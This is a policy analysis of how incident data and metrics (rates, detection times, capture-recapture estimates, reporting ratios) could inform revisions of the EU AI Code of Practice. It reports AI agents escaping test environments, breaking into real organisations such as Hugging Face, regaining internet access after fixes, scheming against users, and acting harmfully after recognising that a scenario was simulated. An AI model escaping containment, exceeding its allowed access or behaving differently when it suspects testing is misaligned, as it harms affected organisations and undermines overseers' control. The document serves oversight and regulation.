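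Records of real use can make tests harder for models to recognise. Evaluators can start a test from the transcript of an incident and let the model continue, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release, using the monitoring under Measure 3.5. The AI Office could infer from a large difference that the company's test results need a wider safety margin. A revision of the code could call for this comparison in every Model Report update.

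### When tests and incidents disagree

Test results and incident data largely agree on cyber offence. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and earlier models had already broken into real organisations. Reviewers can use tests to judge how capable the models are and incidents to identify which safeguards failed.

On 24 July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's judgment that Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk, meaning the risk that a model itself pursues harmful actions. By that day, staff had found the first three break-ins in the company's records. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the risk to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

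Anthropic was right to give the incidents more weight than the test scores. A good test score is indirect evidence that a model will behave well, and that evidence is much weaker once a similar model has behaved badly. The break-ins happened during tests, so they were also partly experimental evidence. Such cases may be the best evidence about loss of control available before a real disaster.

For frequent, mild harms, incident and usage data should normally outweigh test scores. If a chatbot passed every child-safety benchmark but thousands of parents reported that it had upset their children, it would be sensible to conclude that the benchmarks were measuring the wrong thing. It is reasonable to wait for good data on such harms because each incident does limited damage. Experiments can still help show whether the chatbot caused the distress and whether a proposed safeguard reduces it.

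Experiments and forecasts should carry more weight for rare and extreme harms. The lack of an AI-enabled biological attack is weak reassurance, because biological attacks were very rare before AI and a short period without one would be likely even if the risk had risen. When tests conflict, reviewers should rely most on those closest to the actual harm, provided they used recent models. A laboratory trial would normally count for more than a written test, but a trial of models from 2025 shouldn't override a worrying result from a written test in 2026.

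Precaution has drawbacks too. Judging by the trial, a rule based on written tests alone might have greatly overstated how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices in the laboratory. Filters that block dangerous biology can also block vaccine research. A recital in the Code encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities. Reviewers could therefore add a precautionary duty and state which trial result would justify relaxing it, such as a finding, from a sufficiently large trial of current models, that rules out more than a small uplift.

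## Metrics built from incident data and their limits

Incident data rarely include how many people used the models. Researchers who run a laboratory trial know how many people took part, so they can say in advance which result would justify relaxing a rule. Reviewers of the Code, by contrast, will probably see the number of recorded incidents climb every year and will have to work out whether models have become more dangerous or whether people are using them more and reporting more of what goes wrong.

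### Three reasons for a rising count

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw counts mix three things: how often a use of AI causes harm, how much people use it, and how likely someone is to record the harm. As an equation:

recorded incidents = true rate × exposure × probability of being recorded

Suppose that a chatbot becomes safer while its use and the attention it gets both grow:

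| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms per million conversations | 10 | 5 | Halved |
| Conversations | 10 million | 30 million | Tripled |
| Actual harms | 100 | 150 | Up by half |
| Share recorded | 10% | 20% | Doubled |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 30 | Tripled |

The recorded count triples although each conversation has become half as dangerous, and it measures neither the rate of harm nor the actual number of harms. A reviewer needs the rate per million conversations to judge whether a safeguard works, and the actual number, which has risen, to judge whether the harm is large enough to be systemic.

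The share of harms that gets recorded can be very small. *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use* cites an estimate that only about 6% of harmful drug reactions reach voluntary reporting systems, even though medicine has had reporting systems for decades. At that rate, better reporting alone could raise the number of recorded cases sixteenfold with no increase in actual harm.

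Reviewers can compare incident counts from two periods without knowing what share of incidents gets recorded, as long as that share stays the same. In practice, it changes with the news. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, tried to correct for this. They searched the social network X for screenshots and shared chats that showed AI systems secretly pursuing goals their users didn't want, or behaving in related ways. They found 65 credible incidents in the month from 12 October 2025 and 319 in the month to 12 March 2026, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of posts that appeared to describe such behaviour, credible or not, grew only 1.7-fold. Credible incidents per post therefore nearly tripled, so growing attention alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

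This correction doesn't account for how much people used AI agents. If they used them three times as much in March as in October, the number of incidents per use might not have changed. Dividing by posts may also remove some of a real increase, because more incidents give people more to post about.

Mengesha and colleagues also estimated exposure, for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They estimated that when users sought support, chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million of 4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million of 12 million in 2025. Harmful responses rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the rate fell from 60% to 33%. The news entries in the OECD's monitor would have given a very different impression. There were eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates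 and general stories, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The falling rate depends heavily on OpenAI's own figures. The researchers applied the company's single estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning to both years and to all the main chatbots. They took the share of harmful responses from OpenAI's comparison of its models on deliberately difficult conversations. If companion apps popular with teenagers did not improve as ChatGPT did, the calculation would not show it. A regulator couldn't use the result to check OpenAI's claim of improvement, because the claim is one of the inputs.

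After allowing for rough uncertainty in each estimate, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 58.6% probability that exposure was rising while the rate fell, 9.8% that the rate was rising, and 31.6% that the data were inconclusive. They recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. They could not classify cyber-attacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't report failed attempts. Cyber offence is one of the Code's four specified risks, so reviewers will probably lack a usable trend for at least one risk that every signatory must analyse.

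### Rates and the choice of denominator

A rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. Anthropic's disclosure of July 2026 contains the figures for one, which is unusual. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which it got into real organisations' systems:

6 ÷ 141,006 = 4.3 per 100,000 runs

With so few events, the measured rate depends heavily on chance. Its 95% interval, calculated with the standard method for rare events, runs from about 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000. A second batch of tests could produce twice as many break-ins even if the model were no worse.

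Four of the six runs attacked the same company during the same exercise, so Anthropic described three incidents. Counting incidents gives a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.2. Either count is defensible, because the number of runs measures how often a test goes wrong, while the number of incidents is closer to the number of organisations affected. But the interval for runs is too narrow, because it treats the six as independent when four shared a badly configured exercise.

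The denominator makes an even bigger difference. The fourth incident that Anthropic found in August brought the total to seven runs, and its wider search offers two more possible denominators:

| Exposure | Number | Problem runs | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity runs in the first review | 141,006 | 6 | 4.3 |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access in the wider search | 9.2 million | 7 | 0.08 |
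| All transcripts in the wider search | About 481 million | 7 | 0.0015 |

The last rate is almost 3,000 times lower than the first. Most of the extra transcripts gave Claude little opportunity to break in, since many came from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which Claude had instructions to attack a target and a working internet connection. Hours of active work might be better still, because the seven problem runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 such hours, which left much more time for a break-in than a short exercise would.

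Comparisons between organisations are riskier. The UK's AI Security Institute saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, a rate about 1,900 times as high as Anthropic's 4.3 per 100,000. But the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, and an unsanctioned action is not necessarily a break-in, so the two rates are almost no help in judging whose tests were safer.

For products on the market, outsiders usually have no denominator with which to calculate an incident rate. In the pooled databases that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, OpenAI appears in more incidents than any company in their sample of US-listed firms except Alphabet, Google's parent. This partly reflects the size of both companies.

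### When no incident has occurred

A company that finds no incidents can still calculate how high the true rate might be. If each run has probability p of ending in an escape, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a simple rule:

upper 95% bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 tests without an escape, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000. At that rate, a programme as large as the one Anthropic reviewed would produce more than 400 escapes. A company would need three million tests without an escape to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

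The rule also helps reviewers judge a fix. Suppose Anthropic had repaired its test environments and then found no problems in another 141,006 runs. The upper bound on the problem rate would be 2.1 per 100,000 runs. If the earlier runs had included six independent problem runs, and the repairs had done nothing, a clean record would occur by chance about once in 400 attempts. If the earlier problems were counted as three incidents, it would occur about once in 20. A reviewer could therefore find the same result convincing or merely encouraging, depending on how the company had counted earlier break-ins.

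The calculation assumes that the company would have noticed every escape. If its monitors catch only half, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n. The calculation also assumes that future use will resemble past tests, which is doubtful if the next model is more capable.

For catastrophic risks, the sample is tiny. If each year counts as one observation, three years without an AI-enabled biological attack are compatible with a true rate of one attack a year.

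### Estimating unseen incidents

Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can sometimes give a rough estimate of how many incidents are on neither. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch are already marked.

Suppose one database has 120 incidents and another has 90, with 30 on both. The first database contains a third of the incidents on the second. If it also contains a third of all incidents, there must be about 360. A common correction for small numbers gives a slightly lower figure:

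(120 + 1) × (90 + 1) ÷ (30 + 1) − 1 ≈ 354

The two lists together contain 180 different incidents, so about 174 would be missing from both.

This method works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases don't meet that condition because they draw on the same press coverage. If 1,000 incidents happened and newspapers covered 360 of them, two databases that sampled only from newspapers would produce an estimate near 360 and miss the other 640. An extreme case would be comparing the AI Incident Database with the MIT tracker, which relabels the same incidents. The overlap would be complete, so the estimated number of missing incidents would be zero.

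Poor matching causes the opposite error, an overestimate. If editors recognised only 20 of the 30 shared incidents because the two databases described the other 10 differently, the estimate would rise to 523.

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of this method to deaths at sea. It estimates that existing records contain 62–81% of the deaths but only 53–72% of the fatal incidents, because larger disasters are more likely to be recorded. The model allows for factors, such as severity, that make several sources report the same event, but some dependence between sources may remain. AI incidents probably follow the same pattern, with the press more likely to report a death than a lost file. Reviewers should therefore estimate severe and mild incidents separately where they have enough cases.

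The AI Office could use two less similar lists, one of incidents that providers report and one of incidents it learns about through whistleblowers, complaints and affected companies. These sources still overlap, since a newspaper story may prompt a provider to file a report. They would give a better estimate than two collections of news, but would still miss harm that neither the company nor the victim notices.

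### Reporting ratios in medicines safety

Medicine regulators have worked without good denominators for decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to them, but the reports don't show how many people took each drug. To find patterns, analysts check whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug.

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, set out the usual formulas. Applied to AI, a database of 1,000 incident reports might look like this:

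| | Self-harm | Other harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| All other models | 60 | 740 | 800 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other:

(40 ÷ 200) ÷ (60 ÷ 800) = 20% ÷ 7.5% ≈ 2.7

A common rule flags a combination for investigation if it has at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square value of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. Here it is about 26, and Model A would easily pass all three tests.

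Publicity alone could have produced the same result. Suppose Model A originally had 175 reports, of which 15 concerned self-harm, giving an unremarkable ratio of 1.1. A television documentary about Model A and suicide then prompts 25 more families to report older cases. Now 40 of 200 reports concern self-harm and the ratio is 2.7, although the model hasn't changed.

A case in New Zealand shows how large this effect can be. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* examined side-effect reports for venlafaxine, an antidepressant, after patients switched to a generic version. The national monitoring centre received an average of 6 reports a month before any media coverage and about 79 a month during four months of television coverage. Some of the increase may have been real suffering, because people who expect side effects can develop them, but a rise of that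 size is weak evidence about the drug itself.

Data on suicide are particularly prone to this distortion. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor* warns that people may report conspicuous events such as suicidality more readily than less noticeable ones. The same is probably true of chatbots, given the lawsuits and news stories about teenagers' deaths.

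A ratio can also hide a problem. If 800 people sent in copyright complaints about Model A, self-harm would fall from 20% to 4% of its reports and the ratio would drop to about 0.5. All 40 self-harm cases would still be there, but a careless reader might conclude that Model A protected people from self-harm. Cutroneo and colleagues call this masking, and they recommend repeating the calculation without the reports that might cause it. To check for the effect of publicity, they suggest tracking the ratio over time to see whether it rose before or after the news broke.

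Medicines regulators use these ratios as a first filter. Specialists then read the individual reports and look for other explanations before anyone treats the pattern as a safety signal. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using the ratios to estimate risk or to compare the safety of two drugs. Researchers often do so anyway. A review of 100 randomly chosen studies found that many overstated what their ratios showed.

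The method suits rare events that have few other causes. It would work well for an agent deleting a company's database without instructions, because such deletions hardly ever happen without AI. It works poorly for suicide and depression, which are common among people who never use a chatbot.

The AI Office is unlikely to receive enough reports to use such ratios soon. Only 5 to 15 providers fall under the strictest rules, so its staff can read every serious incident report. The ratios are more useful for choosing which of the thousands of entries in public databases to read first.

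### Severity and unlike harms

All the metrics so far count incidents equally, so a lost file weighs as much as a death. Severity scales are meant to correct this. The MIT tracker rates each incident on ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and damage to privacy. It rates each kind three times, for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the labelling model infers from the description. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used the June 2026 version, which had 30 ratings for each of 1,498 incidents, or 44,940 in total.

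The ratings run from 0 to 5 and are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. An average can therefore be meaningless. For example, two incidents rated 3 have the same average as one rated 1 and one rated 5, even if the 5 is a catastrophe.

Giudici and colleagues avoid such averages. They adapt the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, to calculate how unevenly each kind of harm is distributed. Environmental harm, damage to infrastructure and property, physical harm and harm to democracy were the most concentrated, and the researchers suggest that these categories may deserve a closer look. However, the total harm can be small even when the index is high, so the index isn't enough to decide which risks the Code should name.

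Other indices require someone to rank harms by severity first. *AI Harmonics* (2025) combines how often each group of people suffers harm with a ranking of the groups by how severe their harm is. The ranking doesn't have to specify how much more severe one group's harm is than another's.

Scales that cover several kinds of harm contain similar judgements. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a five-level scale with examples for each level. The top level includes more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in property damage, and a worldwide loss of privacy. Taken literally, the lower limits equate one death with $100,000 of damage. Governments in rich countries usually value the prevention of a death at several million dollars. Adding up scores from the scale would apply its implied conversion between deaths and dollars, though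 the scale was probably never meant for that.

A small example shows how much can depend on that rate. Suppose that incidents involving one type of model caused two deaths and 500 frauds of €1,000 each in one year, then one death and 2,000 such frauds in the next:

| Value placed on preventing one death | First year | Second year | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €2.5 million | €3 million | Rises |
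| €3 million | €6.5 million | €5 million | Falls |

The result reverses at €1.5 million, and incident data cannot show which value is right. Reviewers should preferably publish the deaths and the frauds separately. If they need a single figure, they should show whether changing the weights changes the conclusion.

Companies don't always want to set harm thresholds themselves. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found no formal definition of "severe harm" in Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not cause such harm through scheming. In another paper, the company did not set an exact threshold because it considered that a matter for society. This position is reasonable, but under the Code each signatory currently defines its own risk tiers. A revision could set some of the thresholds publicly.

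Raters also disagree about individual cases. Two experts in the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored 52 posts on a nine-point scale for how convincingly each showed scheming. Their agreement was 0.70 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. That is good for a judgement of this kind, but raters could still place a case near a threshold on different sides of it.

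### Measuring how companies respond

Process measures describe what a company does about incidents. They avoid some of the problems above. To see that a provider took four months to notice a break-in, for example, reviewers don't need to know how many people use its model.

**Time to detection** is the interval between the start of an incident and its discovery. The earliest incident in Anthropic's first disclosure dated from April, and staff identified it on 24 July, so detection took between 85 and 114 days. The incident from January took at least six months to detect. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission's reporting template asks for the start, end and detection dates, so the AI Office can calculate this measure for the incidents companies report. The template doesn't define the end date, which could mean the day the harm stopped or the day the company fixed the system.

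The main weakness of detection time as a metric is that it excludes incidents nobody discovers. A company that searches old records will look slower than one that finds only obvious incidents, because it finds incidents that everyone had missed for months.

**Time to report** starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents, and told the public three days after that. Reporting times are easier to verify than detection times, provided the company and the regulator agree on when the company became aware. For OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, the two possible starting dates are 15 days apart.

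**Recurrence after a fix** is the share of fixes after which the same kind of failure happens again within a set period, such as a year. The result depends on how "the same kind of failure" is defined. After OpenAI blocked the weaknesses its agents had used to reach the internet, the agents got back online within days. A company could record this as a new incident because the technical cause was different, but a reviewer interested in containment would call it a recurrence.

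Fixes can also be tested in simulation, which avoids the danger of waiting for another real incident. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran Mythos 5 and newer models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Because the number of runs is known, these figures can be used as recurrence rates. The improvement looks substantial, but the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how they would behave in a real system.

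**The share of incidents that outsiders found first** can reveal gaps in a company's monitoring. Outsiders were first to disclose the activity at Hugging Face, on the German wiki and at RubyGems, whereas Anthropic itself found the four incidents in its assessment. Anthropic looks better in this comparison, but the comparison rests on a handful of cases and leaves out the incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported while testing Mythos 5.

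A company may learn of a high share of its incidents from outsiders because it gives researchers generous access and pays for reports of flaws, rather than because its own monitoring is poor. A more informative measure is the share of incidents found by outsiders that the company had already recorded. If outsiders reported 20 incidents and the company had already recorded 12 of them, its monitoring probably catches about 60% of incidents of that kind. This estimate wouldn't apply to failures that leave no trace outside the company.

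### When a metric becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. When the target is a low count of recorded incidents, a company can meet it by making its model safer, as the regulator wants, or by recording fewer of the incidents that occur.

Anthropic's second, more thorough search raised its count of problem runs from six to seven and its longest detection time from under four months to more than six. If the AI Office had judged companies by those two figures, Anthropic would have scored better by stopping after the first search. A manager aware of this incentive could put other work ahead of another search without hiding anything.

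Companies can also improve a rate by enlarging its denominator. If Anthropic had added a million easy tests with no incidents to its first 141,006, its rate would have fallen from 4.3 to 0.5 per 100,000. Companies could also report several break-ins as one incident, or give a later date for when they became aware of it. Each choice might be defensible on its own, and the AI Office would struggle to prove bad faith.

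Several safeguards would make this harder. The AI Office could define "incident" and "exposure" itself and apply the same definitions to every signatory. It could ask signatories to report how thoroughly they searched for incidents as well as how many they found, so that a low count after a thorough review would look better than a low count after no review. It could also pair measures of conduct with measures of outcomes, as the revised disinformation code does.

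Planted incidents would test a company's monitoring directly. An outside evaluator could insert 20 simulated break-ins into a company's logs without telling the staff who review them. If they found 16, the company's detection rate would be about 80%. Twelve real incidents on record would then suggest a true total of:

12 ÷ 0.8 = 15

With only 20 planted cases, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 13 to 21. The estimate would be too low if the planted break-ins were easier to spot than real ones. Even so, this is one of the few methods that reward a company for finding more break-ins.

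Companies will also have less reason to manipulate a figure if a bad one leads to questions about causes and fixes instead of an automatic fine. The AI Office should therefore use most of these metrics to decide what to investigate, and reserve penalties for conduct it can establish from documents, such as a late report or a false statement.

### What the AI Office can calculate today

The Office can request much of the missing data under the AI Act. The last column of the table describes what the Office could probably calculate now from public sources and the reports providers must already file.

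| Metric | Good for | Data needed | Main error | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of recorded incidents | Finding kinds of harm | A list without duplicates | Mistaking wider use or publicity for danger | Yes |
| Rate | Comparing periods or model versions | Incidents and exposure, with fixed definitions | Choosing an unsuitable denominator | Only where a company publishes both |
| Upper bound after zero incidents | Judging a clean record | Number of runs and share of incidents detected | Assuming that monitors miss nothing | Only where a company publishes its runs |
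| Estimate from two lists | Showing that many incidents are missing | Two independent lists with matched entries | Lists that share sources, which make the total too low | Roughly, from public databases |
| Reporting ratio | Choosing which reports to read first | Hundreds of reports that name the product and the harm | Publicity and masking | For products in public databases |
| Severity score | Sorting cases for review | Ratings with clear examples for each level | Hidden value judgements when someone adds the scores | Yes, from the MIT tracker |
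| Time to detection | Finding weak monitoring | Start and discovery dates | Leaving out incidents nobody discovered | For reported incidents |
| Time to report | Checking deadlines | Date of awareness and date of report | Disputes over when awareness began | For reported incidents |
| Recurrence after a fix | Testing whether a fix worked | Records of fixes, or repeated simulations | Defining "the same failure" too narrowly | For a few well-documented cases |
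| Share found by outsiders | Finding gaps in a company's monitoring | Who found each incident, and when | Penalising companies that welcome researchers | Roughly, from press and provider reports |

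## Deciding which findings should change the Code

Even a well-measured rise in incidents doesn't tell reviewers whether to rewrite the Code. That depends on what the Code required when a failure happened and whether the provider did it. Failures fall into four groups:

| Group | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | The Code had no rule on the failure | Revise the text |
| Ambiguity | The Code had a rule, but providers could reasonably read it in different ways | Issue guidance |
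| Breach | The rule was clear and the provider broke it | Enforce the existing text |
| Failed safeguard | The provider followed a clear rule and the harm happened anyway | Revise the text |

Adding a clause does little to prevent further breaches, because a company that ignored one rule can ignore another. Guidance is usually enough to resolve an ambiguity. For example, the European Commission's study of Commitment 8 focused on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needed clarification. The right response can change over time, though. If most signatories break the same rule, the rule may be unworkable, and if they reject the AI Office's guidance, clearer text may be necessary.

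One incident can involve several failures, so reviewers should classify each one separately. In the Hugging Face break-in, one failure was a gap in the Code, which had no specific rule on containing dangerous tests. Another was an ambiguity about whether a breach of OpenAI's own test systems started the reporting deadline. A third, OpenAI's slow response to its alerts, was probably a breach of the Code, if the Code applied to the test at all.

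It is often hard to tell a breach from a failed safeguard, because a company has an interest in claiming that it followed the rules and the rules were inadequate. Measure 10.1 helps by requiring signatories to keep track of their processes and key decisions on systemic risk and to show them to the AI Office on request.

The Code allows some risk, so harm can occur even when a provider complies and its safeguards are strong enough. Suppose a Model Report estimated that a type of serious incident would happen once every ten years on average. If that estimate were right, the chance of at least one incident in the first year would be about 10%, so a single incident would be only weak evidence against it. The chance of three or more would be about 1 in 6,500, so if that happened, reviewers should doubt both the estimate and the safeguards behind it.

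The table applies this test to five possible changes to the Code.

| Possible change | Group | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Cover incidents in tests of unreleased models | Ambiguity about scope, gap on containment | Guidance on scope and a new containment rule |
| Require separate reports of near misses | Gap | A trial with a narrow definition, then new text |
| Require exposure figures in incident reports | Gap | A new field in the reporting template |
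| Publish totals of reports received | Gap, but not in providers' duties | Publication by the AI Office |
| Add mental-health harm or child abuse imagery to the specified risks | Ambiguity | Guidance on when these harms are systemic |

### Tests of unreleased models

The strongest evidence for a change is that an internal prototype powered about 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The Code already covers some activity before release. In Zacherl's copy, Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to continue developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but that is no substitute for a specific rule on containment.

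Whether the AI Act covers such tests is disputed. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European think tank cep, argues that it does not. The Commission told the news service MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption proves broad enough to cover these cases. Virkkunen considers the existing tools sufficient and says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

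The Commission can explain its interpretation in guidance, but only the courts can settle the question. Meanwhile, a revision could start with tests of released models whose safeguards a company has reduced, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the legal case for covering those tests is much stronger.

As part of a containment rule, signatories could commit to monitoring outgoing traffic during any test of a model's hacking abilities. Wright reports that when agents took unsanctioned actions during the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, the institute's security team noticed the traffic leaving its network and contained the incident within about an hour. It isn't clear how well monitoring would have worked at OpenAI, where the agents got out through a service they were allowed to use.

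ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in drafting the Code, had warned in its critique *GPAI Code of Practice* that the risks of models used only inside a company could "escape", for instance through inadequate safety protocols. The events of 2026 support that warning.

### Near misses

On 5 July 2026, six days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, OpenAI's staff found that someone had taken control of an internal package service. If this was a near miss and OpenAI had reported it, the AI Office could have warned other providers. Anthropic, which began searching its records only after OpenAI's public disclosure, might have started about two weeks earlier.

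The German wiki is a less dramatic example. The Next Web points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting that a model behaved in unintended ways without concrete consequences, and the Code doesn't require separate reports of near misses.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, opposed such a duty, arguing that near misses were an unclear category that went beyond the AI Act and that companies should concentrate their limited resources on confirmed incidents. Sidhu and colleagues, however, cite researchers who favour mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses, and note that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically.

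The objection about scope is reasonable, because the Code's definition of a near miss, read broadly, might include every dangerous request that a chatbot refuses. A narrower duty could exclude these refusals by applying only when a model took a potentially harmful action and a safeguard that its Model Report relied on had failed.

The legal objection is stronger because the Act's definition of a serious incident covers only actual harm. The AI Office would have to base the duty on providers' separate obligation to assess and reduce systemic risks.

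Nobody outside the companies knows how many reports even the narrower definition would produce. If ten providers each had 50 such cases a year, the AI Office would receive about two every working day. Its safety unit has just over 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and they have many other duties. Before proposing new text, the Office could ask a few signatories to apply the definition to six months of past records. If the number of cases was manageable, signatories could send short quarterly lists, and full reports only on request.

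### Exposure figures

Readers could use Anthropic's count of 141,006 test runs to estimate how often its agents broke into real systems, and to see how uncertain that estimate was. Measure 9.2 doesn't require incident reports to include such a count. But signatories should already have some of the data, because Appendix 1.3.3 treats the number of users as a possible source of systemic risk and Measure 7.1 calls for a description of how people have used the model.

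Sidhu and colleagues note that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, has proposed a reporting format that would include how frequently a harm occurs. They also warn that companies may not know even the number of people harmed when they first report an incident. It would make sense to ask companies for exposure in the final report and, where possible, for an estimate in the first one.

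Companies will probably object that usage figures are commercially sensitive. The industry paper opposed a related requirement to document how much computing power a model uses in operation, arguing that it went beyond the Act. But the AI Office must keep the reports confidential, and a range is often enough. If one model causes a problem in 1 to 3 of every million conversations and another in 50 to 100, reviewers can see the difference without exact numbers.

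Adding a field for these figures to the Commission's template would show whether companies can supply them. The main uncertainty is whether companies can count how much their models are used through other companies' products or after people download them. If they can't, a rule requiring precise figures would lead them to guess.

### Published totals

When the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, news outlets gave conflicting accounts of which incident it concerned. That confusion is a good reason to publish official totals. Public databases are a poor substitute. For example, the OECD's monitor has two entries for the Hugging Face break-in, dated 21 and 28 July 2026. The first, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), says that the agents stole no customer data. The second, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach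 Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), adds four more platforms and mentions data theft.

Measure 10.2 covers public summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports, not incident reports. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* called for more detailed rules on those summaries, and ALLAI doubted that summaries would provide much transparency. Neither asked specifically for totals of incident reports. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives a more general reason to publish such totals: observing real incidents can help resolve political and factual disagreements about AI.

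The AI Office could publish yearly totals by type of harm without revising the Code, because the Code sets out what providers do and the Office already has the reports. California will have to publish such totals from 2027. The Office should count incidents and give the number of reports separately. To avoid identifying a company, it could merge small categories or publish them a year later.

The first total might be very low because so few companies report, but it would still be useful. If the AI Office had received two reports in a year when the press described ten incidents that seemed reportable, reviewers would know to look for under-reporting.

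### Mental-health harm and child abuse imagery

Appendix 1.1 already names public mental health and child sexual abuse material among the risks that signatories must consider, but not among those they must always analyse in full. The strongest evidence on mental health is OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, together with lawsuits over individual deaths. Public databases contain many cases involving sexual imagery of children, such as the fake nude images that pupils in Almendralejo made of their classmates.

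These harms are serious, but if reviewers added them to the four specified risks, Measure 4.1 would require signatories to use capability-based tiers for them. For other risks, signatories can use different criteria if tiers don't fit. The danger to users' mental health may depend more on how long people talk to a chatbot, how it responds and how many vulnerable people use it than on any particular capability. If reviewers add this risk to the list, they should also change Measure 4.1 to allow criteria based on reach or observed harm.

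Another obstacle is that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. For child abuse imagery, reviewers would need to know whether frontier models add much to what older, freely available image generators can do. For mental health, they would need to know whether more capable models do more harm per conversation. A provider could investigate this by randomly assigning users to a stronger or weaker model and tracking their outcomes, with their consent and suitable protections.

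Industry is likely to oppose a longer list. The paper on the third draft proposed removing even harmful manipulation, arguing that the risk depends too much on the finished product to be assessed in a model. ALLAI pressed the drafters to give fundamental rights more weight and welcomed the final text's broader treatment of them. According to Uuk, members of the Advisory Forum discussed AI companions as a possible subject for advice at their November meeting.

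For now, guidance is the better response. The AI Office could specify what evidence would show that harm to mental health is a systemic risk, and require signatories that exclude this risk to explain why. If they kept excluding it despite good evidence that advanced models made it worse, the case for adding it to the list would be strong.

### Arguments over using incident data

Incident data describes models that companies may have replaced by the time a revision takes effect. A rule written around the package service that OpenAI's agents used might not cover the next escape route. But a gap in the Code remains after a company releases a new model. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that incident reports show where evaluations and documentation fell short, which helps regulators adjust their requirements.

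Reviewers can also word a rule so that it lasts longer. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, describe a dilemma in which very specific rules soon become obsolete and vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. A rule that no test may make unauthorised connections to outside systems would outlast one that names a particular software tool, and guidance could then list current techniques. Industry has asked for something similar in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, which called for measures that focus more on outcomes and prescribe less.

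Frequent changes would burden companies, which would have to study each new text, change their procedures and decide whether to sign again. The same people might also have to investigate incidents. Companies could also leave the Code. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft. Most leading Western developers eventually signed the final text, so such threats do not reliably predict what companies will do. They still deserve some weight, because the drafters made concessions before those developers signed. Reviewers can limit the burden by combining changes, announcing them well in advance and removing requirements that have proved useless.

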